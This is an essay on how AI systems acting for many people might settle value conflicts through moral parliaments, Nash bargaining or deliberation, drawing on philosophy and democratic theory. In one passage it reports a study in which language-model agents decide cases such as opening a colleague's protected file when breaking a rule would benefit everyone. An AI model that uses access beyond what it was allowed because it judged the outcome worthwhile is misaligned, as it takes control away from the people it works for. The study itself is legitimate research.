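# Deliberation and bargaining among delegates for divergent human values

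## Moral theories, people and the delegates who speak for them

An AI system that acts for many people will face questions they disagree on. Under one family of proposals, it would decide such questions roughly as a parliament does. Each set of values has delegates, who may be people or AI systems. The delegates make offers, perhaps argue, and then vote or strike a deal. Each delegate speaks and votes for a principal, the person or group whose values it represents. The proposals differ mostly in what the delegates' discussion is allowed to change. In pure bargaining, delegates trade offers, concessions and threats while everyone's values stay fixed. In deliberation, they exchange reasons, which may change what a participant believes or wants.

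The phrase "human values" is hard to pin down. If it means the specific preferences that everyone shares, the set is effectively empty because people value conflicting things, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). If it means ideals such as justice or welfare, most people endorse them, but they are too coarse to determine what a system should do in a particular case. A parliament leaves visible the clusters of people whose judgements rest on incompatible values, while averaging can hide them behind one moderate answer. Because averaging can hide this conflict, *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats alignment as a problem of deciding which values should govern relations among people who disagree.

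### The moral parliament

The parliamentary idea began as an answer to the question of what one person should do when she is unsure what is right, such as whether eating meat is wrong. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. When she is unsure about a fact, such as whether it will rain, the standard method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest sum. This method does not obviously carry over to moral uncertainty, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), a blog post on joint work with his colleague Toby Ord. Many moral theories deny that one should always maximise anything, and even those that agree on maximising may count in different units. If one theory counts total happiness and another counts average happiness, an action might add five units to the total and take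 two off the average, and nothing in either theory fixes how many units of one are worth a unit of the other.

In what Bostrom called a kind of metaphor, a person gives a probability to each moral theory they take seriously, and each theory has delegates in an imagined assembly in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. Someone who gave 90 per cent to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism would live selfishly for the most part, but might donate some income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to get that.

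Newberry and Ord (2021) later set out the idea more formally in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, with a worked example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, listed from most to least beneficial to her. She divides her credence, or degree of belief, among four views. Human Welfare holds that only human welfare counts. Vertebrate Welfare adds animals such as pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible. Animal Welfare counts clams as well. No Pork forbids eating pork whatever the consequences. The three welfare views are utilitarian, so each permits only the dish that produces the most welfare among those it counts.

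| View | Kira's credence | What it lets her eat |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | only the pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | only the linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | only the curry |
| No Pork | 20% | the linguine or the curry |

Kira could follow the theory she believes most and eat the pie, though she thinks doing so is 60 per cent likely to be wrong. She could choose the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 30 plus 20 per cent, but this rule treats eating a slightly less pleasant meal and slaughtering an animal as equally serious mistakes. Or she could score every dish on every theory, weight the scores by credence and choose the highest total, which is plausibly the curry. That requires a common scale for comparing an absolute prohibition with a sum of welfare, and philosophers have no accepted way to build one. Scoring also gives extreme views too much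 influence. A theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person could dominate her decisions even if she gives it hardly any credence.

Newberry and Ord instead seat a hundred delegates: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. The delegates negotiate, for example by trading votes or proposing a compromise. They then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the dish and that each dish's chance will equal its share of the votes. Every group except Human Welfare firmly opposes the pie, only Animal Welfare firmly opposes the linguine, and no group firmly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the curry is the most plausible outcome.

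That is a judgement about how the talks would go, and for a single dinner I would doubt it if not for one further provision. Curry is Human Welfare's last choice, so any lottery would be at least as good for its forty delegates as a deal for curry. Vertebrate Welfare's thirty delegates also prefer the linguine, and Animal Welfare's ten have nothing on this menu to offer them.

Thirty delegates rank the linguine first, forty rank it second and twenty more find it acceptable, so it is easier to agree on than the curry. The curry could still win, because Newberry and Ord let delegates trade across several decisions. Animal Welfare's delegates could then give up their votes on something they care less about in exchange for a meal without clams.

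The model's advantages do not depend on that verdict. Seats depend only on credence, so Kira needs no common scale, and a theory gains no influence when its adherents declare every question momentous. Splitting utilitarianism into ten near-identical variants leaves the same number of delegates voting the same way. However, the parliament's choices can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three theories each hold a third of the seats and rank three options in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect. It shrinks as more decisions go into one negotiation, but it vanishes only when the parliament settles a whole life's choices at once, and nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide.

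### From theories to people

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, recommend a parliamentary approach to aligning AI, and other writers have given the seats to people. John (2025), writing on who should decide the long-term future, favours forms of democracy in which everyone's moral theories get a place in a "real life moral parliament". *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) contains a prompt that instructs a language model to list everyone involved in a situation and the ways of handling it, simulate the negotiation these people would hold, and treat whatever they agree on as the moral answer. The parties in this negotiation are the people with something at stake, whichever theories they hold.

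An assembly of this sort can be called a value parliament. Its delegates represent the values that different people hold, and a value has seats because people hold it, however likely it is to be true. For example, a hundred people who share a canteen that serves one dish a day might divide 40, 30, 10 and 20, just as Kira's credence did. Kira's 40 is an estimate, which a strong argument for animal welfare ought to lower. But forty people in the canteen are entitled to forty seats even if the other sixty think they are wrong.

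Persuasion also changes a person's credences rather than the views of the delegates who represent moral theories. If Kira reads a convincing book about pigs, she may move fifteen points of credence from Human Welfare to Vertebrate Welfare, and her next parliament will seat 25 delegates for the first and 45 for the second. Human Welfare is a fixed set of claims, so someone who comes to believe that pigs matter has left the theory without changing it.

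The diners can change their minds. One may vote against curry because she mistakenly believes that a lunch without meat has no protein. Another may be undecided about pigs and have something like Kira's parliament in his own head. A third may be persuaded by a neighbour. Any of the forty can also complain that a delegate accepted curry on their behalf when they would never have accepted it themselves, a complaint nobody can make when the theory Human Welfare loses a vote on dinner.

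The imaginary parliament also relies on stipulations that fail with real people. Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail among the delegates but admitted that he had no full specification of what that meant. His remark appears in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion thread in which volunteers tried to turn the model into mathematics. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates believe a lottery will decide the vote, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They concede that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the trick.

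In an early exchange about persuasion in the same thread, one participant suggested that delegates might trade changes to their own utility functions (the scores they give to outcomes) instead of votes, and return to their original scores after the vote. Another replied that the less personal the delegates are, the better the model keeps the hard parts of moral reasoning inside them and out of the mathematics. This seems right when delegates represent theories, since a theory can't be persuaded, but it is a much weaker point when each delegate answers to a person who might want to hear the argument.

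### Arguing and bargaining

Whether delegates argue or bargain therefore matters more when they speak for people. The usual starting point is the political theorist Jon Elster's distinction, from his studies of constitution-making, between these two ways of reaching agreement. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a 1995 chapter, Elster describes people who argue as trying to persuade each other with assertions they present as valid. People who bargain exchange threats and promises that they need the other side to find credible. Damele, in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, quotes Elster's later wording, which sets "criteria of validity" against "criteria of credibility". The test of an argument is therefore whether its claims are true or right and support the conclusion, while the test of an offer or threat is whether the speaker could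 and would carry it out.

Some subjects can be argued about but not bargained over. A union and an employer can bargain over pay, but not over factual questions such as what other trades earn, how healthy the firm's finances are or what inflation will be. Elster notes that they often argue about these questions during pay talks.

Delegates can easily blur the line between deliberation and bargaining on purpose by presenting threats as warnings. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, recounts an exchange at the Philadelphia convention of 1787. Gunning Bedford said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris answered that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. Both sides later rephrased their threats as warnings. Unlike a threat, which concerns what the speaker will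 do, a warning concerns what will happen whatever the speaker does, so it can be judged true or false like any factual claim. In the Polish talks of 1989, the government's negotiators took care never to threaten Soviet intervention, but warned of it as something neither side wanted.

Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) place pure arguing and pure bargaining at opposite ends of a continuum, with most real talks somewhere between. In *Explicating Social Action*, Eriksen (2009) accepts the distinction but objects to how Elster uses it. Elster takes self-interested bargaining as the default explanation because motives are hard to observe. Eriksen replies that bargaining is just as hard to identify as arguing, so researchers should decide each case on the evidence.

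Damele's account of the drafting of the Italian constitution shows how hard it can be to tell persuasion from concession. Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, had signed a motion to confine the text to essential norms. In closed committee he moved part of the way towards the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti, who wanted the constitution to set out a programme, and the committee agreed on an ambiguously worded compromise. Togliatti may have persuaded him, or Fanfani may have made a concession and presented it as a change of mind. Damele allows that such a change can help people agree even if it isn't genuine.

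### What talk may change

People who ask whether delegates should "deliberate" often treat three questions as one: whether delegates may talk at all, whether talking may change their beliefs about facts, and whether it may change their values. A designer could let delegates talk but forbid both kinds of change, or let them correct each other's factual beliefs while keeping their values fixed.

At the canteen, a delegate might offer to vote for pie on Friday if the others vote for curry today. If they accept, votes change without anyone changing their mind. Now suppose a diner prefers the clam linguine because he thinks clams feel nothing, and his delegate finds good evidence that they feel pain. The delegate's vote may change, though the diner still cares about suffering as he did before. Elster calls this a change in derived preferences, which depend on beliefs about which means lead to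 which ends. A diner who had never cared about animals, and who now accepts that pain matters whoever feels it, has changed a fundamental preference. Elster thinks normative argument can bring about this kind of change too, though perhaps less often.

In pure bargaining, delegates can correct their factual beliefs but cannot change their values. The simplest model in the 2014 thread is stricter. Each of a hundred members has a fixed score for every bill and knows everyone else's scores, so discussion can only produce deals. Another participant suggested replacing the discussion with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. The prompt in *Resource Rational Contractualism* instructs the model to have its stakeholders discuss the situation as rational actors seeking mutual benefit, but it doesn't specify whether they may learn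 facts from one another or come to want something different. Theorists of democracy have long disputed whether politics should combine existing preferences, which they call aggregation, or change them through discussion. Elster laid out the main positions in *The Market and the Forum* (1986).

The values of AI delegates may shift even if nobody decided that they should. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates between language models over everyday moral dilemmas. In debates that began in disagreement, the researchers looked for "inherited values", meaning values that a model cited after changing its verdict and that only its opponent had cited in the first round. They found such values in several pairings of models. A model can cite a value without holding it, so this measure cannot distinguish a model that now gives weight to a new value from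 one that has picked up its opponent's vocabulary. A principal would want to know which had happened before letting the delegate vote.

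## Bargaining between delegates whose values are fixed

In pure bargaining, each delegate scores the possible outcomes on its principal's values and keeps those scores throughout. A principal whose delegate cites a new value after a debate may wonder whether it still speaks for her, and keeping the scores fixed removes that worry. Fixed scores also allow a designer to calculate a deal, whereas Newberry and Ord had to judge how the talks over Kira's dinner would go.

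### Calculating the deal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, worked out such a calculation for moral theories, and it applies to people with little change. It starts with the feasible options, including lotteries, so delegates who cannot agree on either of two dishes can still agree to toss a coin. Each delegate then gives every option a score, called a utility, that reflects her attitude to risk. If she scores her favourite option 1, her least favourite 0 and a third 0.7, she is indifferent between having the third for certain and taking a 70 per cent chance of her favourite and a 30 per cent chance of her least favourite.

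The calculation also needs a disagreement point, meaning the score each delegate ends up with if the talks fail, and a weight for each delegate. The weights correspond to shares of the seats. For two delegates, A with weight w and B with weight 1 − w, every option then has a Nash product:

(A's score − A's no-deal score)^w × (B's score − B's no-deal score)^(1 − w)

The asymmetric Nash bargaining solution is the option or lottery with the largest product. "Asymmetric" means that the weights may differ.

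Because the rule multiplies the sides' gains, an option that gains one side nothing has a product of zero, however much the other side gains. The rule also keeps two advantages of the parliament. It needs no common scale, because if B multiplies all its scores by a thousand, every product grows by the same factor and the winner stays the same. Splitting a group in two also changes nothing, because the weights are exponents.

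Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options. The first is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, the second 0.7 to each, and the third 0 to A and 1 to B. Both sides get 0 if the talks fail. With equal weights, the middle option has a product of 0.7, while a coin toss between the extremes gives each side 0.5, for a product of 0.5. The middle option beats every other option and lottery when A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. If one percentage point of probability moves from the middle option to A's favourite, A gains 0.003 and B loses 0.007. Since both sides start from the same score, the move raises the product only if 0.003 times A's weight exceeds 0.007 times B's, which requires A's weight to be above 0.7. The lower limit follows by symmetry.

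At a weight of 0.9, then, A gets more than the compromise would give. The solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A's favourite and a one-third chance of the middle option, worth 0.9 to A and about 0.23 to B. Adding up weighted scores would also select the middle option for weights between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 it would select A's favourite, which is worth nothing to B. If a randomly drawn delegate decided, A would again expect 0.9, but B would expect only 0.1.

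### If the talks fail

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what would actually happen without a deal, such as a strike. Moral theories in one person's head do not really negotiate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider several candidates: each side's worst score among the available options, the expected result of letting a randomly drawn delegate decide, or something outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing. Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* had also disagreed about this. One took the random draw to be the natural baseline. Another suggested the life of a typical person, who is kind to their family, cheats a little on their taxes and does not murder anyone.

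The choice decides much of the outcome. In the three-option example, with A's weight at 0.9, it more than halves what B gets:

| If the talks fail | Exponents for A and B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| each side gets its worst score (0 and 0) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| a randomly drawn delegate decides (0.9 and 0.1) | equal | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| a randomly drawn delegate decides (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

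The last row counts A's greater weight twice, first in the draw and then in the exponents, and B gains almost nothing by negotiating.

Even an option that nobody wants can move the disagreement point. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker named Abdullah is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both views. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the first view and 0 on the second, and eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans scores 15 and 9. The fourth proposal, to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals, scores −50 and 0.

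Suppose the two views have equal weight and the disagreement point is each view's worst score among the three serious applications, which is 10 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view. The Nash solution is then to eradicate the disease. If Abdullah also considers the rat experiments, the all-species score at the disagreement point drops to −50, and the Nash solution changes to cash transfers. Delegates for the humans-only view would therefore have a reason to propose an option they do not want. To address this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the disagreement point without any option that another option beats on one view and at least matches on every other.

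Without a deal, two delegates can undo each other's work. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone torn between moral theories should divide her donations among them in proportion to her credence in each. In their example, Jane is equally drawn to the view that creating happy people is good and the view that bringing people into existence is wrong. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two donations cancel out. Both views rank malaria nets higher than this outcome, but each delegate does better by its own values to fund its favourite, whatever the other does with its half.

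Kaczmarek and colleagues also imagine a flooding mine with giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other. One view counts all animals equally, and the other gives a canary a quarter of a giraffe's status. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first view and 5 on the second, and blocking neither, which saves some of each, scores 16 and 8. If each delegate takes half the bricks and partly blocks its preferred shaft, every animal dies. If that outcome is the disagreement point and the delegates have equal weight, the Nash solution is to block neither shaft, which neither view ranks first.

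### Threats

Among people, the no-deal outcome is usually real, and the parties can change it. Suppose A and B must agree on what share x of a budget goes to B's project, with the rest going to A's. B wants x to be 1 and A wants it to be 0, so x is B's score and 1 − x is A's. If they don't agree, the money stays locked up and both get nothing. With equal weights the product of x and 1 − x is largest at x = 0.5. (This is the simplest version of the case, and its arithmetic changes again if someone can persuade one of the delegates.)

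Now suppose A can credibly threaten to leave B at −0.4 if the talks fail, while losing nothing itself. If B's share of the budget is x, B's gain from a deal becomes x + 0.4 and A's is still 1 − x. The product of the two gains is largest at x = 0.3, so a fifth of the budget moves from B to A although neither side's values or weights have changed. A threat to leave B at −1 would give A the whole budget. The split favors the side that a breakdown would hurt less. If carrying out the first threat also left A at −0.4, x would return to 0.5, and if it left A at −0.1, x would be 0.35.

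Weights offer limited protection. Even if A has 99 per cent of the weight and B has 1 per cent, B takes the entire budget when it can leave A at −99. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, in general, a theory hardly anyone believes prevails if a breakdown in bargaining would be far worse for its rivals than for it. In their setting, a modeller chooses the disagreement point and could create this situation by mistake, but a small group of people with a sufficiently terrible threat could create it on purpose.

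But bargaining also has large benefits. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes moral trade, in which people with different values each concede on what matters less to them. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, he can start recycling in return for her not littering, and both think the world has improved. People with common-sense values might settle the Milky Way while total utilitarians take the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The essay suggests that superintelligent delegates could find many such deals and bind the parties with contracts they cannot break. Trade helps least when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes, as worshippers of two different gods might.

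The Forethought essay treats threats as the main danger to this prospect. In its example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. In a trade, by contrast, both parties can think the world is better because the other was there.

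In the budget example so far, the threat only moved money, because B gave in. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, it destroys value. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of this. A then expects three quarters of 0.7, or 0.525, which is still more than the 0.5 it would get without threatening. B expects only 0.125, so together they expect 0.65, compared with 1 under a peaceful deal. A gains by threatening as long as the chance of refusal is below two in seven.

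The Forethought essay argues that the losses from threats could be very large. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, so most of the value of the future could be lost even if groups used only a small fraction of their resources to carry out threats. People with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of what they have to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. The unbreakable contracts that make trade easier would presumably also make threats more believable.

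A parliament's designer could make it ignore threats by setting each party's no-deal score at what that party would have had if the others had never been there. In the budget example, this restores the even split. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* similarly counts an agreement as a contract only if it is free of deception, manipulation and coercion. Ignoring threats works well when the delegates are imaginary, but a real group can leave the parliament and carry out its threat elsewhere. The rule therefore needs enforcement, and the groups with the strongest threats have the least reason to accept it. According to Forethought's essay, a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would probably not be both acceptable to everyone and stable.

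### A lottery that never takes place

Newberry and Ord try to protect minorities by having Kira's delegates use proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under majority voting, a bloc with 51 of 100 seats can ignore everyone else. Under the lottery, the same bloc has a 49 per cent chance of losing if all the others oppose it, so it has a reason to offer even a small group something for its votes.

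The three-option example shows how much a small group can gain by bargaining. With 90 delegates for A and 10 for B, a lottery without any deal is worth 0.9 to A's side and 0.1 to B's. B's ten delegates could offer to switch to the middle option if some of A's delegates join them. If 5 to 23 of A's delegates do, both sides can expect more than before. With 23, the expected values are about 0.90 for A's side and 0.23 for B's, almost exactly the Nash solution in the first row of the table.

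A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that nearly everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this, as Bostrom had, by leading the delegates to expect a lottery but then choosing the option with the most votes. In this example, A's favourite still has at least 67 votes after the deal, so it wins every time. B's delegates bargained for 0.23 and receive 0, which is less than their ten votes were supposed to be worth without a deal. They would also find out fairly soon, because an honest lottery would pass over a compromise with 33 votes ten times in a row only about 2 per cent of the time.

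The false belief can also backfire on a majority. Suppose that in the canteen 72 delegates would be content with any of four meat-free dishes and loathe the pork pie, which the other 28 want. Because the 72 believe in the lottery, they see no need to agree on one dish and give each of the four 18 votes, so the pie wins with 28.

AI delegates might be easier to fool than members of a real parliament, since a designer could erase their memories between sessions. But their principals would still see the results, and some would ask how the voting works. A principal who ratified a trade of votes would be approving a deal based on a false account of what the votes are worth. Hiding the rule from the principals too would mean deceiving the people the parliament is supposed to serve. The device therefore does not work when the delegates represent people instead of theories. Once everyone knows the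 real rule, A's 90 delegates have no reason to offer B anything when there is only one vote.

A parliament that doesn't deceive its delegates could run the lottery and accept the occasional bad draw. It could also calculate the Nash solution directly, although at a weight of 0.9 that solution is itself a lottery. If the decision is repeated, the parliament can avoid both lotteries and deception by alternating between options. For example, a canteen that serves A's favourite two days out of three and the compromise on the third gives each side the same average payoff as the Nash solution.

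### What fixed values protect and what they cost

The best argument for keeping values fixed is that nobody can talk a delegate out of what its principal wants. Principals can check the delegate's scores against their own views before the talks, then check the deal against those scores afterwards. A small group also keeps its bargaining power. B's 10 per cent is worth 0.23 however well A's delegates argue, whereas in an open debate a minority might lose influence because the other side had more or better speakers. Delegates who disagree about a fact can bet on it.

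A delegate whose values are fixed can still lie about them. In the three-option example with equal weights, suppose B claims that the middle option is worth only 0.4 to B. The Nash solution then becomes a lottery with a five-sixths chance of the middle option and a one-sixth chance of B's favourite. B's true score rises from 0.7 to 0.75, and A's falls from 0.7 to 0.58. Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems also reward misrepresentation, and that a modeller can assume that delegates in an imaginary parliament are honest. A parliament representing real people would need independent evidence of what they want.

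Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one version of its main rival, which puts all the theories' scores on a comparable scale and adds them up, weighted by credence. One of their two main complaints was that the Nash product depends only on each side's average result. Splitting a charity budget equally between poverty and animal welfare therefore counts as no better than tossing a coin for all of it, and they doubted that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. This objection seems even stronger in a value parliament, where the coin toss would leave one group of real people with nothing.

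The second complaint is that the answer depends on how many decisions the delegates settle at once. In one example, Jenny is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The utilitarian delegate cares far more about the donation than about the killing, and the common-sense delegate has the opposite priorities. If Jenny settles each question separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives both delegates an average score of 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she settles them together, the Nash solution is to kill nobody and give the money to reducing extinction risk, and both delegates score 9.

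Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a defect, since any choice of bundle smaller than a whole life's decisions looks arbitrary. For a parliament of people, it is also an argument for large bundles, because trading across issues lets both sides reach 9 without anyone changing their mind. But it gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have since softened their verdict, and the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024), leaves open which approach is better.

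*Resource Rational Contractualism* treats the Nash product, with each party's gain measured from a baseline without cooperation, as one good way to define the ideal agreement. It proposes that an AI system look for that agreement using the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the effort the method takes. Applying a ready-made rule takes the least effort, simulating a negotiation takes more, and convening the people themselves takes the most. In this account, actual bargaining matters most in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite settlement.

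The researchers tried part of this on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague it cannot reach. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on those cases. Models told to simulate a bargain used the most computation and got nearly everything right. Models told to choose between the two methods used an intermediate amount and were highly accurate on the easy cases. The researchers had worked out the right answers to the difficult cases by asking what the parties would agree to, so the bargaining models' near-perfect score mainly shows that they can carry out the method.

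*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) examines whether people think the Nash product picks fair compromises. It asked American adults to choose the best of three health proposals affecting three equal groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, and another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the larger product of savings, although their sum is smaller.

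In scenarios where the two rules selected different options, people who saw only the numbers chose the product rule's option in 116 of 216 answers and the sum rule's option in 37. With charts, people chose the product rule's option in 145 to 165 answers and the sum rule's in 24 to 38. When both rules selected the same proposal, people without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, not far above the third expected from guessing. The product rule also did better than a rule that maximises what the worst-off group gets, and than a sum with a penalty for inequality.

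These results support the Nash product as a standard of fairness, at least among Americans judging simple cases from the outside. In the real data sets that Moore and colleagues examined, the sum and the product disagreed in at most about 1.5 per cent of cases (1,521 of 98,694 in the largest set), so the choice of rule seldom makes a difference. The study's scenarios gave every group the same starting point, and no group could hurt another by walking away. The study therefore does not show whether people would still find the product fair when one side had improved its position with a threat.

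## The dispute between aggregative and deliberative democracy

The Nash product, the sum rule and the majority vote are all forms of aggregation because they combine preferences as they stand. The aggregative view of democracy holds that citizens have opposed interests and politics should find a fair compromise between them. The deliberative view holds that a decision binds the people who lose only if the others can justify it to them with reasons.

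### Preferences as they stand

Gutmann and Thompson's *What Deliberative Democracy Means* describes two ways of aggregating preferences. A government can put a question to the vote, or officials can find out what people want and use it in something like a cost-benefit analysis, correcting preferences that rest on false information. Neither method requires people to defend what they want, so a canteen diner's preference for pork pie counts the same whatever his reasons.

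Gutmann and Thompson favour deliberation, but they grant that aggregation has large advantages. A vote or a calculation produces a definite answer, and people with opposed moral views can often agree on how to count. Officials who take preferences as given also don't tell citizens what they ought to want.

Elster set out the case against the aggregative view in his 1986 essay. One problem is that people may misstate their preferences. He reports that a voter acting alone never gains by lying under only two kinds of rule. One makes somebody a dictator, and the other is the lottery that Kira's delegates believe in, where each option's chance equals the share of voters who rank it first. Even under the lottery, voters who coordinate can gain by abandoning their first choices, as B's ten delegates could by backing the compromise. Under other rules, misstated preferences may lead to a winner that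 everybody secretly likes less than some alternative.

Honest preferences can be a poor guide too. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A government that relied on his stated preferences could give the grapes to others without counting a loss to him, even though he dislikes them only because he expects to go without. People can also want things because their neighbours do them or because they have always done them themselves. Elster says that such wants lack autonomy because their source lies outside the person. This is harder to correct than misinformation, because a woman who has stopped wanting a job that nobody would give her has made no factual mistake.

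Elster's main objection is that aggregation treats voters as shoppers. A shopper's choices mostly affect the shopper, so others have little standing to question them. Voters choose for other people, who may reasonably object to living with choices made out of spite or resignation. Counting preferences could stop neighbours from dumping garbage in one another's backyards, but it would not stop them from leaving the garbage to future generations.

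A defender of aggregation can answer that somebody would have to decide which preferences are defective, and would soon use that power for their own benefit. Elster takes this danger seriously, but he replies that censorship is not the only alternative to counting preferences, because people can also change their own preferences when they discuss them in public.

Gutmann and Thompson add that existing preferences partly reflect who already has power, and that aggregation gives citizens no way to challenge the method of aggregation itself. Designers of a value parliament meet this problem early, because the Nash solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. A delegate who thinks the chosen point is unfair cannot express that through its scores and has to argue instead.

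### Decisions that need reasons

Mansbridge (2006), in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, traces much of the modern theory to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. His 1962 study of the eighteenth-century public described private people debating matters of common concern, moved only by "the authority of the better argument". He thought this public declined once more people gained a political voice, because they brought conflicts of interest with them and laws became compromises between competing pressures. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen later turned the ideal into a test, by which an outcome is legitimate if and only if free and equal people could agree to it on the basis of reasons.

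The version of deliberative democracy that Gutmann and Thompson defend does not require agreement. Citizens and officials must give one another reasons that people looking for fair terms could not reasonably reject. Everyone must be able to understand these reasons, so an appeal to divine revelation alone is not enough. The discussion must end in a binding decision, and people must be free to reopen the question later. Their example is the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They do not regard it as a model of deliberation, and it probably could not have prevented the war. But because the government had given the threat of weapons of mass destruction as a reason, its critics had a specific claim to check afterwards, which they would not have had if the government had merely won a vote.

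In their view, people accept a defeat more readily when others have weighed their claim on its merits than when the other side had more bargaining power. Where disagreement persists, each side should look for the justification that minimises its differences with its opponents. On same-sex unions, for instance, the state could give all couples the same legal rights while leaving religious associations free not to recognise some of these unions. This would not give either side everything it wants, but both could continue to argue for their position.

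Oregon tried both methods in the early 1990s. It could not pay for every treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so a commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit. Capping a tooth ranked much higher than removing an appendix, and after a public outcry officials could no longer defend the list. The commission judged public opinion too unformed for a referendum. It held community meetings, revised the list in response and consulted again. Most observers thought the new list was better. Although the size of the budget was not on the agreed agenda, some participants objected that the scheme rationed care only among the poor. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money.

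Gutmann and Thompson count this as a success for deliberation, but they admit that the poor people whom the scheme affected most were largely absent and that a vote in the legislature settled the remaining disputes. The case cannot show how much deliberation contributed, because the outcry came before the meetings and legislators facing angry voters might have raised the budget anyway. But a ballot on the ranking would not have given anyone a chance to say that the rationing itself was unfair.

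Some theorists value discussion because it educates the participants or expresses respect for them. Elster thinks a constitution cannot coherently be justified by such benefits, because people gain them only while trying to achieve something else. The Chartists, for example, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect from their struggle because they believed it might succeed. Gutmann and Thompson partly agree, arguing that a process that usually led to bad decisions would be a poor way of showing respect.

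Elster also asks why public debate would make people less selfish. Speakers cannot offer "it is good for me" as a reason for others to agree, so they must at least pay lip service to the common good. The theory also needs a psychological premise, that people who keep professing concern for others eventually acquire it. Elster finds this plausible when the reasons themselves persuade. If speakers merely adjust their wants to match what they have been saying, their new preferences are no more autonomous than those of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

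### Who wins an argument

Discussion can also favour people who are good at it. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some citizens are more likely to be heard than others, whatever the quality of their reasons. She drew on studies of American juries, in which high-status white men tend to talk more. Iris Marion Young, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), objected that the usual norms of argument reward general, orderly and dispassionate speech, a style learned through education and privilege. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people tell their own experience without having to present it as a shared concern, and Young wanted more for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

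In 1986, Elster raised the related worry that if people had to join in discussion in order to vote, those who did would come mostly from privileged groups, and some would take part because they wanted power. Delegates could reduce this inequality, since a shy person's delegate may speak as fluently as anyone else's. But the delegate would still depend on what its principal had managed to tell it.

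Cohen, quoted in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Farrell, 2009), answers that unequal power makes the ideal hard to apply but does not count against the ideal itself. People may need a rough balance of power before they will listen to reason, and accepting the ideal does not require believing that reasoning together is always possible. This is a fair defence of a standard for judging decisions, but it gives less help to someone choosing a procedure for unequal parties. Elster warns that a procedure closer to the ideal need not work better than one further away. A little discussion can be worse than none if it persuades some people to set their interests aside while others go on pursuing theirs.

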